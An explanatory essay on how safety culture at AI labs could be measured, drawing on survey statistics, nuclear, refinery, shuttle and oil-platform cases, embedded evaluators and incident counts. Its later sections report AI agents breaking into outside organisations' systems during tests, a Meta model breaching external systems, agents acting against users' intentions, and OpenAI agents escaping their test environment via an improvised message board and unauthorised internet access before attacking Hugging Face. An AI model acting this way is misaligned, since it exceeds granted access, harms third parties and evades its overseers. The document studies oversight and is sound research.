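An AI lab could use the same method. Staff might rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "When a deadline is close, my manager still expects us to finish the safety tests" and "If I reported my own testing mistake, it would count against me". Agreement with the second statement is a bad sign, so the analyst reverses its scale (a 5 becomes a 1) before averaging.

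Averaging by team matters because a company-wide average can hide the team that most needs attention. Suppose nine of a lab's ten equal-sized teams average 4.3 and the tenth, which runs the largest training jobs, averages 2.0. The company-wide average is still 4.07, which looks healthy.

### Testing whether a team agrees

A team's average describes a shared climate only if its members see roughly the same thing. To test this, researchers often use a score that the organisational psychologists Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed in 1984. It compares the spread of the team's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

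agreement = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people chose among the five points at random, the mean would be 3 and the squared distances would be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. A team whose answers have a variance of 0.5 therefore scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. By convention, many researchers accept 0.7 or more as enough agreement to use the team's average.

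The table shows the score for three invented teams of five. It uses the standard formula for sample variance, which divides the sum of squared distances by four instead of five.

| Team | Answers | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Infrastructure | 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5, usually reset to 0 |
| Product | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

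The first two teams have the same average, but it describes only the first team well. The person who answered 1 on the infrastructure team may be in a bad mood, or may be the only one there who has ever reported a problem. An assessor can't tell which from the score, and so should treat low agreement as a reason to talk to the team. The product team's perfect score is also ambiguous, because five people could give it whether they trusted their manager or were afraid of him.

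The score also depends on the assumption about random answers. People who have no shared view of their team may still lean towards the favourable end of the scale out of politeness. If 30% of such people would answer 5, 40% would answer 4, 20% would answer 3 and 10% would answer 2, the comparison variance is about 0.9. The testing team's agreement then falls from 0.75 to about 0.44, below the usual threshold. In contrast, the version of the formula for questionnaires with several items raises the score. It gives 0.97 for a team with an observed variance of 0.5 on each of ten items, because it treats the items as repeated measurements of one thing. If a lab reported only "high agreement", readers could not tell how much of it came from these choices.

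### How the IAEA assesses a nuclear plant

The IAEA's 2016 manual, *Performing Safety Culture Self-Assessments*, combines questionnaires with interviews, focus groups, observation and a review of documents. Assessors first describe the culture as they find it, including the assumptions that seem to lie behind what people do and say. They compare this description with the IAEA's list of characteristics of a strong safety culture only afterwards, because if they started with the list, they would tend to find what was on it.

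During the descriptive stage at an AI lab, assessors might notice that staff call a safety sign-off "getting unblocked". No policy would contain the phrase and no survey would ask about it, but it suggests that staff see the review as an obstacle. Because one piece of slang is weak evidence, the assessors would then check whether launch records and interviews supported this interpretation.

The manual gives plants a method for assessing themselves. The IAEA also sends visiting experts, called Operational Safety Review Teams, when a government invites them. According to *Affirmative safety*, these teams read documents, interview and survey staff, watch them carry out operating procedures, and examine the organisation's past decisions. Examining past decisions helps to correct for staff behaving better than usual during the visit, because a plant can't change how it handled a conflict between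 a repair and the production schedule two years earlier.

These teams provide recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. They don't award a grade, which makes the results useful to the plant's managers but hard to use for ranking plants, or labs, by culture.

### The Baker Panel at BP

The best-known inside assessment of a company's safety culture followed an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture and management at its five US refineries. BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, which reported in January 2007.

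The panel surveyed employees and contractors at the five sites. Its anonymous questionnaire covered six topics:

- reporting of safety problems
- commitment to safety
- supervisors' involvement
- procedures and equipment
- workers' power to act on safety concerns
- training

The panel and its staff also interviewed people at every level, from hourly workers to senior executives, and held public meetings near the refineries. They read BP's internal audits and incident records, and technical consultants examined the sites.

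The results differed sharply between BP's refineries. The panel described the atmosphere at Cherry Point as very positive, open and trusting, but found that BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A single outside grade for "BP's safety culture" would therefore have been wrong about at least some of the five refineries, even though they all answered to the same top management. A frontier lab could be just as uneven, with a careful model-testing team and a careless infrastructure team.

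The panel's most influential finding was that falling injury rates had given BP false confidence in its process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, which covers falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, and managers took the lower injury rates as a sign that process safety was also acceptable. Corroded pipes, faulty alarms and overdue inspections may hurt nobody for years, so a refinery can have fewer and fewer falls while its risk of an explosion grows.

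An AI lab could make the same mistake if it tracked how often its chatbot gives users harmful answers and took a falling rate as reassurance about what its models might do in internal use. Even an accurate rate would be weak evidence of how a model would behave with access to the lab's own code and computers.

The Baker Panel supports the case for inside measurement because no outsider could have compared injury figures with overdue inspections, or Cherry Point's staff with Toledo's. It is weaker evidence that inside measurement gives warning in time, because the panel arrived after 15 people had died, when everyone at BP knew what it was looking for. At least one reassuring survey elsewhere has also preceded a disaster. BP gave the panel access under heavy public pressure of a kind most AI labs have not yet faced.

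### Proposals to look inside AI labs

*Affirmative safety* would put the burden of proof on AI developers. A company would have to show regulators that its activities kept each major risk below a set threshold, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. Its evidence would include material on safety culture, information security and emergency response. The proposal gives illustrative numerical thresholds for risks but no scale for scoring culture, and the IAEA teams it takes as a model don't provide one either.

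*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, describes access in much more detail. It defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, and records of governance and of how the company allocates computing power. Their access would depend on how much confidence the audit was meant to provide.

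The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access to confidential information and a broader review of the organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the proposal. A second-level audit of culture would therefore still depend on some trust that managers had not prepared their staff for the interviews.

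*Frontier AI Auditing* treats safety culture as slow to change. It recommends periodic in-depth assessments of culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that can change overnight, such as a model's settings. This timetable suits a stable company better than one whose staff doubles in a year or whose safety team loses its leaders in a week. An auditor could address this by also reassessing culture after such events.

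Some of these ideas have already reached regulation. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, companies undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
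- Staff can communicate openly about decisions on serious risks and challenge them.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds staff every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
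- It does not retaliate against staff who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

An outsider could check the whistleblowing policy and might hear about retaliation, but checking most of the other signs requires access to staff or records. The code lists the signs as examples joined by "and/or", so a company could cite its policy and its leaders' speeches without ever running a survey. The code also sets no pass mark for the survey and doesn't require companies to publish the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

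No frontier lab is known to have published a safety-climate survey of its staff, although some may run them privately. Lack of expertise does not convincingly explain this. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its employees use AI, for which it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed internal usage data. The study was about productivity and working life, but it combined three of the methods an inside assessment of safety culture needs.

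### What embedded evaluators may see

Since September 2026, labs have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expected them to assess how it operates, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and find blind spots. This nearly describes a culture assessment, although Anthropic calls it evaluation and the work with Accenture, a consulting firm, centres on testing models and safeguards.

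The most detailed arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. METR can therefore watch ordinary work for months, which is much harder to stage than a two-day visit.

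METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether material falls into one of these categories. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

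In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining questions such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether models have tried to do so in internal use.

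One of Apollo's conditions would be a serious obstacle to any study of culture. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can test an engineer's claim that a monitoring system misses certain behaviour. But if ten engineers say that their managers brush off warnings, the conversations may be the only evidence, and OpenAI would have to confirm an unflattering account of itself before Apollo could publish it. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions, which might hint at a problem but wouldn't tell readers what the engineers said.

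These arrangements mainly cover models, training and safeguards. None is a safety culture assessment in the IAEA's sense, and none of the published terms includes a staff questionnaire. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support them.

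### Cost, secrecy and flattering answers

Embedded evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But most of the work they describe is technical, and studying culture costs far less. A 20-minute questionnaire for a lab's 3,000 employees would take 1,000 hours in total, or about half of one employee's working year. Interviews and observation would cost more and need skilled people, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models. Cost is a stronger objection for small developers and for regulators who would have to assess many companies at once.

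An auditor's source of funding may matter more than the amount. Critics of METR's arrangement with Anthropic see possible conflicts of interest and point to failures in the auditing industry, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

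Secrecy has already limited what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

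A lab would rarely need to withhold culture survey results to protect its technology. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that 62% of a lab's infrastructure staff feel able to delay a launch. A lab might still withhold the figure to avoid bad press, lawsuits or worried investors. But it could publish the questions, the response rate, and the averages and agreement scores for all but the smallest teams without revealing any technical secret.

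Publishing such detail would also answer part of a complaint by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on assessors' opaque judgement, especially when no settled method exists for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Methods for assessing culture are better established but still involve a good deal of judgement. If assessors publish only a verdict that a lab's culture is "strong", other experts can't check it, and assessors who used different questionnaires can't compare their labs.

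The hardest objection is that staff may tell assessors what they want to hear. Employees may fear for their jobs, feel loyal to colleagues or hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. IT之家 reported in October that Anthropic was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that it had featured safety prominently in its presentation to investors. An employee with shares would have a financial reason to answer a published safety survey favourably, even if nobody pressured her.

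Anonymity makes staff less afraid to answer critically, but it does little to stop loyalty or financial interest from influencing their answers. It is also hard to preserve when scores are averaged by team, because a single low score in a team of four is easy to trace. Researchers often withhold results for very small groups, but a lab's most important safety teams may be among the smallest. An outside firm can reduce the problem by holding the raw answers and showing managers only results for larger groups.

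Staff who don't answer a survey create further uncertainty. Suppose 60% of staff return a questionnaire and 90% of them say they can raise concerns without fear. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the others feel safe, to 94%, if all of them do. The lab could announce that it had easily passed the Future of Life Institute's 70% mark, although the true figure might be below it.

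Assessors can rely less on opinions by asking about events. Someone asked "Do you feel able to raise concerns?" may say yes out of politeness, so it is more useful to ask "When did you last raise one, and what happened?" and check the date and outcome against the records, if they are available. If several people describe the same ignored warning and the records contain it, the finding no longer depends on any one person's candor. The method works less well when everyone has learned not to raise concerns, because there will be no warnings to look up. The assessor then has to start from problems the lab is already known to have had, and ask who noticed them first and whom they told.

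## The view that culture should not be measured at all

Some critics think that scorecards and staff surveys wrongly assume that safety culture is a property of a company, like the pressure in a tank, that anyone could measure with the right instrument. These critics object to scoring how people at a company deal with danger, though few object to studying it. They make three separate claims: that "safety culture" has no agreed meaning, that investigators read a bad culture into organisations after accidents, and that treating culture as something managers can adjust distracts from power, incentives and design.

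### Sixteen definitions

In 2000 the Dutch psychologist Frank Guldenmund reviewed the research that followed Zohar's factory study. He found sixteen definitions, nine of safety climate and seven of safety culture, most of them very general. He reprinted the review in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) and added some later doubts.

The choice of definition can change whether a lab is judged to have a strong safety culture. In 1991 Cox and Cox defined safety culture as the attitudes, beliefs, perceptions and values that employees share about safety. Pidgeon's definition from the same year also included social and technical practices. If every engineer at an AI lab worries about dangerous models, but the release timetable leaves no time to test for them, the lab has a strong safety culture by Cox and Cox's definition and a doubtful one by Pidgeon's.

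Researchers also disagreed about what their questionnaires had measured. In 1986 Brown and Holmes tried to reproduce Zohar's eight topics with 425 people at ten American companies and found three. Dedobbeleer and Béland tested those three on construction sites in 1991 and found two. In 1995 Coyle, Sleeman and Adams surveyed two very similar organisations that cared for elderly people, to see whether the same topics would appear in both. They found seven in one organisation and three in the other.

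Guldenmund concluded that most researchers had shown only that their questions looked sensible, which is called face validity. Very few had reported whether the answers predicted anything. He also noted that Schein's three-level model, which he uses himself, is hard to prove wrong because it fits an organisation whether or not its visible practices express its hidden assumptions.

More research has not settled the matter. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, still found a "plethora of definitions" that confused companies as well as academics. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) partly blame the narrowing of "culture" to safety alone, which risks losing the rigour the concept has in anthropology and sociology. Many anthropologists try to describe a culture without grading it, but nobody can be neutral about a refinery explosion. Guldenmund calls the marriage of safety and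 culture unhappy but prolific.

He still advised researchers to be consistent, use several methods and work closely with the company they are studying. This advice is reasonable because disagreement about definitions harms comparisons between labs more than comparisons of one lab over time. If a lab asks the same teams the same questions every six months, and the share who expect their manager to protect testing time falls from 80% to 50%, the lab has learned something, whatever it calls the result.

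### Reading culture backwards from an accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It found, among other things, that managers relied on past success instead of sound engineering and that barriers within the organisation stifled disagreement. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had tried to get pictures of the damaged area, and managers had cancelled the request.

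Perhaps no one would have called these traits faults if the foam had missed the wing. Foam had come loose on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and the shuttles had landed with damage that technicians could repair. Managers who refused to delay a mission over foam might have won praise for keeping to the schedule. In 1995 a panel led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, had called the shuttle a mature and reliable system and recommended less oversight by NASA. Eight years later, the Board treated this thinking as part of the problem.

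However, in March 2000, before the crash, a review team led by Henry McDonald, the director of a NASA research centre, had warned the shuttle programme against accepting risks merely because earlier flights had succeeded. The Board said almost exactly the same thing three years later, so its diagnosis can't have come entirely from hindsight. But anyone judging NASA in 2002 would have had both Kraft's reassurance and McDonald's warning, without the later accident to help them decide which to believe.

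Sociologist Susan Silbey's *Taming Prometheus* (2009) describes how federal inspectors changed their verdict on a chemical plant after an accident. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a similar accident. Federal inspectors had earlier declared that plant to be in good working order, but now they called it "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of long-standing violations. If the violations were as old as the inspectors said, many must have been there to find on the earlier visit.

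*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) argues that investigators who blame a bad decision on poor culture may stop looking for its causes. For example, if they write that staff ignored a procedure because of "poor culture", the company may simply enforce the procedure more strictly, when in fact nobody could follow it in the time available.

Assessors who go by results can also make the opposite mistake, and grade an organisation as excellent when it has been lucky. Silbey recounts how the political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified archives to find out why no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident. He found repeated near misses, and periods of high alert in which the military had broken its own protocols against accidental detonation.

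Assessors could measure how much hindsight affects their judgment. Two groups of reviewers would read the same account of a lab's decision to release a model and grade the decision, but only one group would learn that the model later caused harm. Any difference between their average grades would be the effect of knowing the outcome.

### The survey before the Snorre Alpha blowout

*Assessing safety culture* (2009), by the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen, compares a safety culture survey taken before a serious accident with the findings of two investigations after it, to see what the survey could have predicted. It is rare to have both a survey from before an accident and a detailed investigation from after it. Staff on Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, answered the survey in 2003, and the platform had a gas blowout in 2004.

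The accident happened in a well with a long history of trouble. According to Equinor Industriminne, a company history site, drillers dealt with a stuck drillstring and a hole in the casing in the 1990s, and the operator, Statoil, found the well damaged and shut it down in December 2003. On 28 November 2004, a crew lost control of the well while preparing to drill a new branch from it, and gas came up through the seabed beneath the platform. The gas did not ignite, and most of the staff left by helicopter. World Oil (2008) reports that about 35 stayed behind to regain control.

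The survey had given a favourable picture of safety on the platform, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority counted 28 breaches of the regulations and found serious failings at all levels of the organisation. In its own account of the causes, Statoil (now Equinor) listed unsystematic planning, confusion about responsibilities after a reorganisation, and too little understanding of risky operations (Equinor, 2005). The company also acknowledged that the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, which is the kind of weakness a culture survey ought to pick up.

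Several explanations are possible. Staff may have answered politely, or thought of falls and cuts when the survey asked about safety, as managers at BP did. People who had never worked elsewhere may have had nothing to compare their platform with. Statoil had taken over the platform only in January 2003 and was still absorbing its staff, so conditions may also have worsened in the year or so between the survey and the blowout.

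Hindsight may also have biased the investigations. Using Snorre Alpha to discredit surveys requires trusting the investigators, so the sceptics can't also argue that nobody should trust what investigators say about culture after an accident. Some of the findings depend much less on hindsight than others. An investigator can compare a drilling plan with the rules in force on the day and get the same answer whether or not the well blew out. But it is easier to conclude that managers did not welcome questions "sufficiently" once everyone knows which question someone should have asked.

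Antonsen's study covers one platform and one accident, so it can't show how often favourable surveys precede disasters, but it does show that a favourable survey can miss serious problems. An AI lab that published excellent survey results would still have to show that its plans for a risky training run met its own rules.

### Power, incentives and design

Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles published between 2000 and 2007 that mentioned safety culture, against 570 in the previous decade. She connects the term's popularity with a period when governments loosened regulation, trade unions lost members, and responsibility for safety shifted towards individuals as a result. She says only that the two trends go together, and the counts can't establish the connection. Her criticism of the research is easier to check. She found hardly any mention of power, conflict or inequality in the literature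 promoting safety culture. Researchers often measured the attitudes of the lowest-ranking workers, who had the least say over staffing, budgets or the pace of work.

BP, for example, named worker fatigue as a root cause of the Texas City explosion, although fatigue was common at its other refineries too. The Baker Panel traced the fatigue to a management policy of meeting production needs through routine overtime instead of hiring more people. A campaign to make workers more alert would not have changed this policy.

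*Unsafe at any AUC* applies a similar argument to AI companies, where targets may reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no veto. A healthy culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that such decisions will sometimes lose it money. The paper gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in an internal test that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it.

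Design can matter more than anyone's attitude. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. Federal investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that the car's design let people stop paying attention for long periods. Similarly, an AI lab can train staff to be careful about which passwords they give an AI agent, or it can build the system so the agent never gets passwords to anything important.

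### Judging practices instead

Sceptics of culture scores would rather ask about specific practices, such as who can stop a training run, how long the lab takes to fix a known problem, and whether safety staff report to someone outside product management. These questions have factual answers, and if an answer is unsatisfactory, the lab knows which practice to change.

An engineer on the night shift needs more than permission to stop a run. Under Dobbe's four conditions for controlling a system safely, she needs a clear goal, including a list of things the model must never do. She must be able to see what the model is doing, and to pause it herself without first calling a vice-president. She also needs to understand the system well enough to tell a harmless glitch from the start of something worse. If any of these is missing, her authority to stop the run is of little use.

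A lab's average repair time can mislead because it leaves out problems the lab never fixed. Suppose staff report ten safety problems in January, and by the end of June the lab has fixed eight, each within five days, and has not touched the other two. The lab can truthfully report an average repair time of five days or less. A better figure is the share of problems still open after 30 days, which is 20% here, along with a note of how serious those problems are.

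An assessor examining reporting lines should ask who sets the safety team's budget and pay, as well as who the team reports to. The Columbia Board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. It concluded that NASA's culture was bad, and recommended an independent technical authority with control over waivers of safety requirements, as well as a safety office with its own budget. A sceptic of measuring culture could support both changes.

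Software companies already use a rule that managers agree to before they know what they will have to give up. In site reliability engineering, which is the work of keeping large online services running, a company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. A service that has to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team holds back new features. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, leaders can often still overrule the team, but they have to accept a formal review afterwards, which is meant to make overruling burdensome.

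The method suits outages because they are common, easy to count and bad for business. A lab could not sensibly set a monthly allowance for models escaping its control, but it could specify which test result would block a launch, name who can waive the block and publish every waiver.

### What the word "culture" was for

Practices are difficult to judge because people can keep them on paper and ignore them. NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger disaster in 1986, but in 2003 the Columbia Board found that the office still lacked the authority and independence it needed. Staff at Snorre Alpha broke its rules on well control. INSAG introduced the word "culture" after Chernobyl to explain failures of this kind.

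*Unsafe at any AUC* accepts much of this reply. It says documents are useful only when people use them to work through real decisions, and it cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because the rest of the team knew the dissent was only a role. So the paper warns against installing a culture like software, but it also holds that individual practices work only inside a safety culture.

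A sceptic can answer that assessors should look for signs of use. The table shows how the evidence would differ for an AI lab.

| Practice | Evidence that it exists on paper | Evidence that people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run | A policy lets any engineer pause training | Records of past pauses, and how the people who ordered them fared at their next pay review |
| Fixing problems | Every report gets an owner and a deadline | The age of every report, including open ones, and who granted extensions |
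| Independent safety staff | The head of safety reports to the board | Launches that the head of safety opposed, and what happened to them |

Even records of use need interpretation. The crew who saved Snorre Alpha restored the main power in violation of several safety regulations, because they needed it to pump drilling mud into the well. Wackers and Coeckelbergh, writing in World Oil, credit the recovery to the crew's imagination in working out what was happening. An auditor counting violations would have marked the crew down for restoring the power. If nobody at a lab has paused a run in two years, the auditor has no records to read and has to ask engineers what they expect would happen to them if they paused one, which is a question about culture.

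The case against measuring culture at all therefore fails, but parts of the sceptics' argument are right. Disagreement over definitions is a good reason to reject rankings of labs whose assessors measured different things. Hindsight is a good reason to discount verdicts that first appear after an accident, but not warnings written down beforehand, as those of McDonald's team were. Silbey's point about power is almost entirely right, since a lab that pays its managers for fast releases has a problem whatever its staff say in a survey.

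Labs could also test a practice before they need it. Some software companies deliberately break parts of their own running systems to see whether staff notice and recover (a method called chaos engineering). An AI lab could plant a convincing false sign of danger in a training run without warning the night shift, then see whether anyone stopped the run and how long that took. If an engineer did stop it, the lab could also check what her manager said to her the next morning, before he learned it was a drill.

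## What an incident record shows

A planted alarm would test a lab under controlled conditions. Real incidents happen without those controls, but outsiders hear about some of them and can easily count them. Comparing labs by these counts can be misleading, because labs differ in how hard they look for problems and how much they make public. A lab with a long list of incidents may be more careful than one with a short list.

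### How events become a public count

An incident enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it:

public count = events that happened × share noticed × share disclosed

The last term is the share of noticed events that become public, whether through the lab, a victim or a journalist. Suppose Lab A has 20 events in a year and notices 80% of them, and 75% of those become public. Its public count is 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 12. Lab B has 40 events and notices 25% of them, and 20% of those become public, for a public count of 40 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2. Lab B's record looks better because it has one-sixth as many public events, even though it had twice as many events in total.

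Lab B's managers may not realise how misleading their record is. They have withheld eight of the ten events they know about, but nobody at the lab knows about the other thirty. If better monitoring let them notice 50% of events and they still disclosed one in five of those, the public count would rise from 2 to 4 with no change in what the models did. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the lab's disclosed incidents had doubled.

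A better safety culture should reduce the number of incidents, but it should also raise the share that staff notice and report. The public count can therefore go up or down when culture improves. A trend in one lab's count is informative only if its monitoring and disclosure policy have stayed roughly the same.

The formula also assumes that people count each event once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. In August 2026 it had two entries for what appears to be a single break-in by a Meta model. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the model altered another company's systems. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents for Meta and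 would have to choose between conflicting accounts to grade their severity.

### Incidents per what?

A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of tests a lab ran or the hours its models worked. Three incidents would be alarming in a thousand tests but might be a good record in a million.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic later explained that each of those six runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. A run that ends after five minutes gives a model far less opportunity to do harm, so incidents per hour would be easier to compare between labs than incidents per run.

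Even a lab with a clean record can have a substantial risk of incidents. If each test has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often set this chance at 5% and solve for p to find the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is about 3/n when n is large. A lab with no incidents in 300 tests can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, it would have about 1,000 incidents if it ran 100,000 similar tests the following year.

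This calculation assumes that staff would notice every incident. If they noticed only a quarter, the upper limit would be four times as high, at 12/n, or 4% after 300 clean tests. The calculation also assumes that next year's models will behave like this year's, which is a poor assumption when the company is trying to make its models more capable.

### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

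Amy Edmondson, an American scholar of organisations, came across the problem with incident counts in a study of drug errors, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where investigators had spent six months looking for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff. Separately, staff filled in a questionnaire about their teamwork and the nurse who managed their unit.

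The recorded rates ranged from about 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. To Edmondson's surprise, units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly tended to have more recorded errors. She suspected that their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

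With only eight units, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Edmondson also had no independent count of actual errors, so she could not say how much of the tenfold difference came from openness rather than from differences in patients, drugs or care. Her study shows that a higher count can accompany better leadership, but not that the units with more recorded errors were safer.

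*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), by the psychologist Tahira Probst and two colleagues, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti, compared two counts of injuries at 38 contractors on one large construction site in the north-western United States. One count came from the injury logs that firms keep under federal law, and the other from the medical data of an insurance programme run by the site's owner. If a firm left an injury out of its log, the worker's treatment would still appear in the insurance data. The study also measured each firm's safety climate with a questionnaire for 1,390 workers.

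The logs showed 3.11 injuries a year per 100 workers. The insurance data showed another 10.90 per 100 that should have been in the logs, so the firms had recorded only about 22% of eligible injuries. Firms with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at firms with a good one.

The difference between these percentages is large enough to reverse a ranking of firms by injuries. If two firms each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the one with the good climate 53. The first firm could have almost 2.8 times as many injuries as the second before its log showed the same number. BP's managers had wrongly treated a falling injury rate as evidence about the risk of explosions, but these logs were an unreliable measure even of injuries.

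The insurance data were not perfect either, since they would miss an injury that a worker never took to a doctor. The survey also can't show whether a poor climate leads firms to hide injuries or workers rate the climate as poor because they have seen injuries hidden.

AI labs have no equivalent of the site owner's insurer, but an outsider with access to confidential records can come close. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report drew on extensive non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To get an under-reporting rate like Probst's, someone would have to check how many of the 44 the labs had already made public.

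### Who knew what at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and released a longer technical report the same day. From these and press coverage, readers can trace what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

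| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the message board and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. Staff repair the affected service, and testing resumes |
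| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
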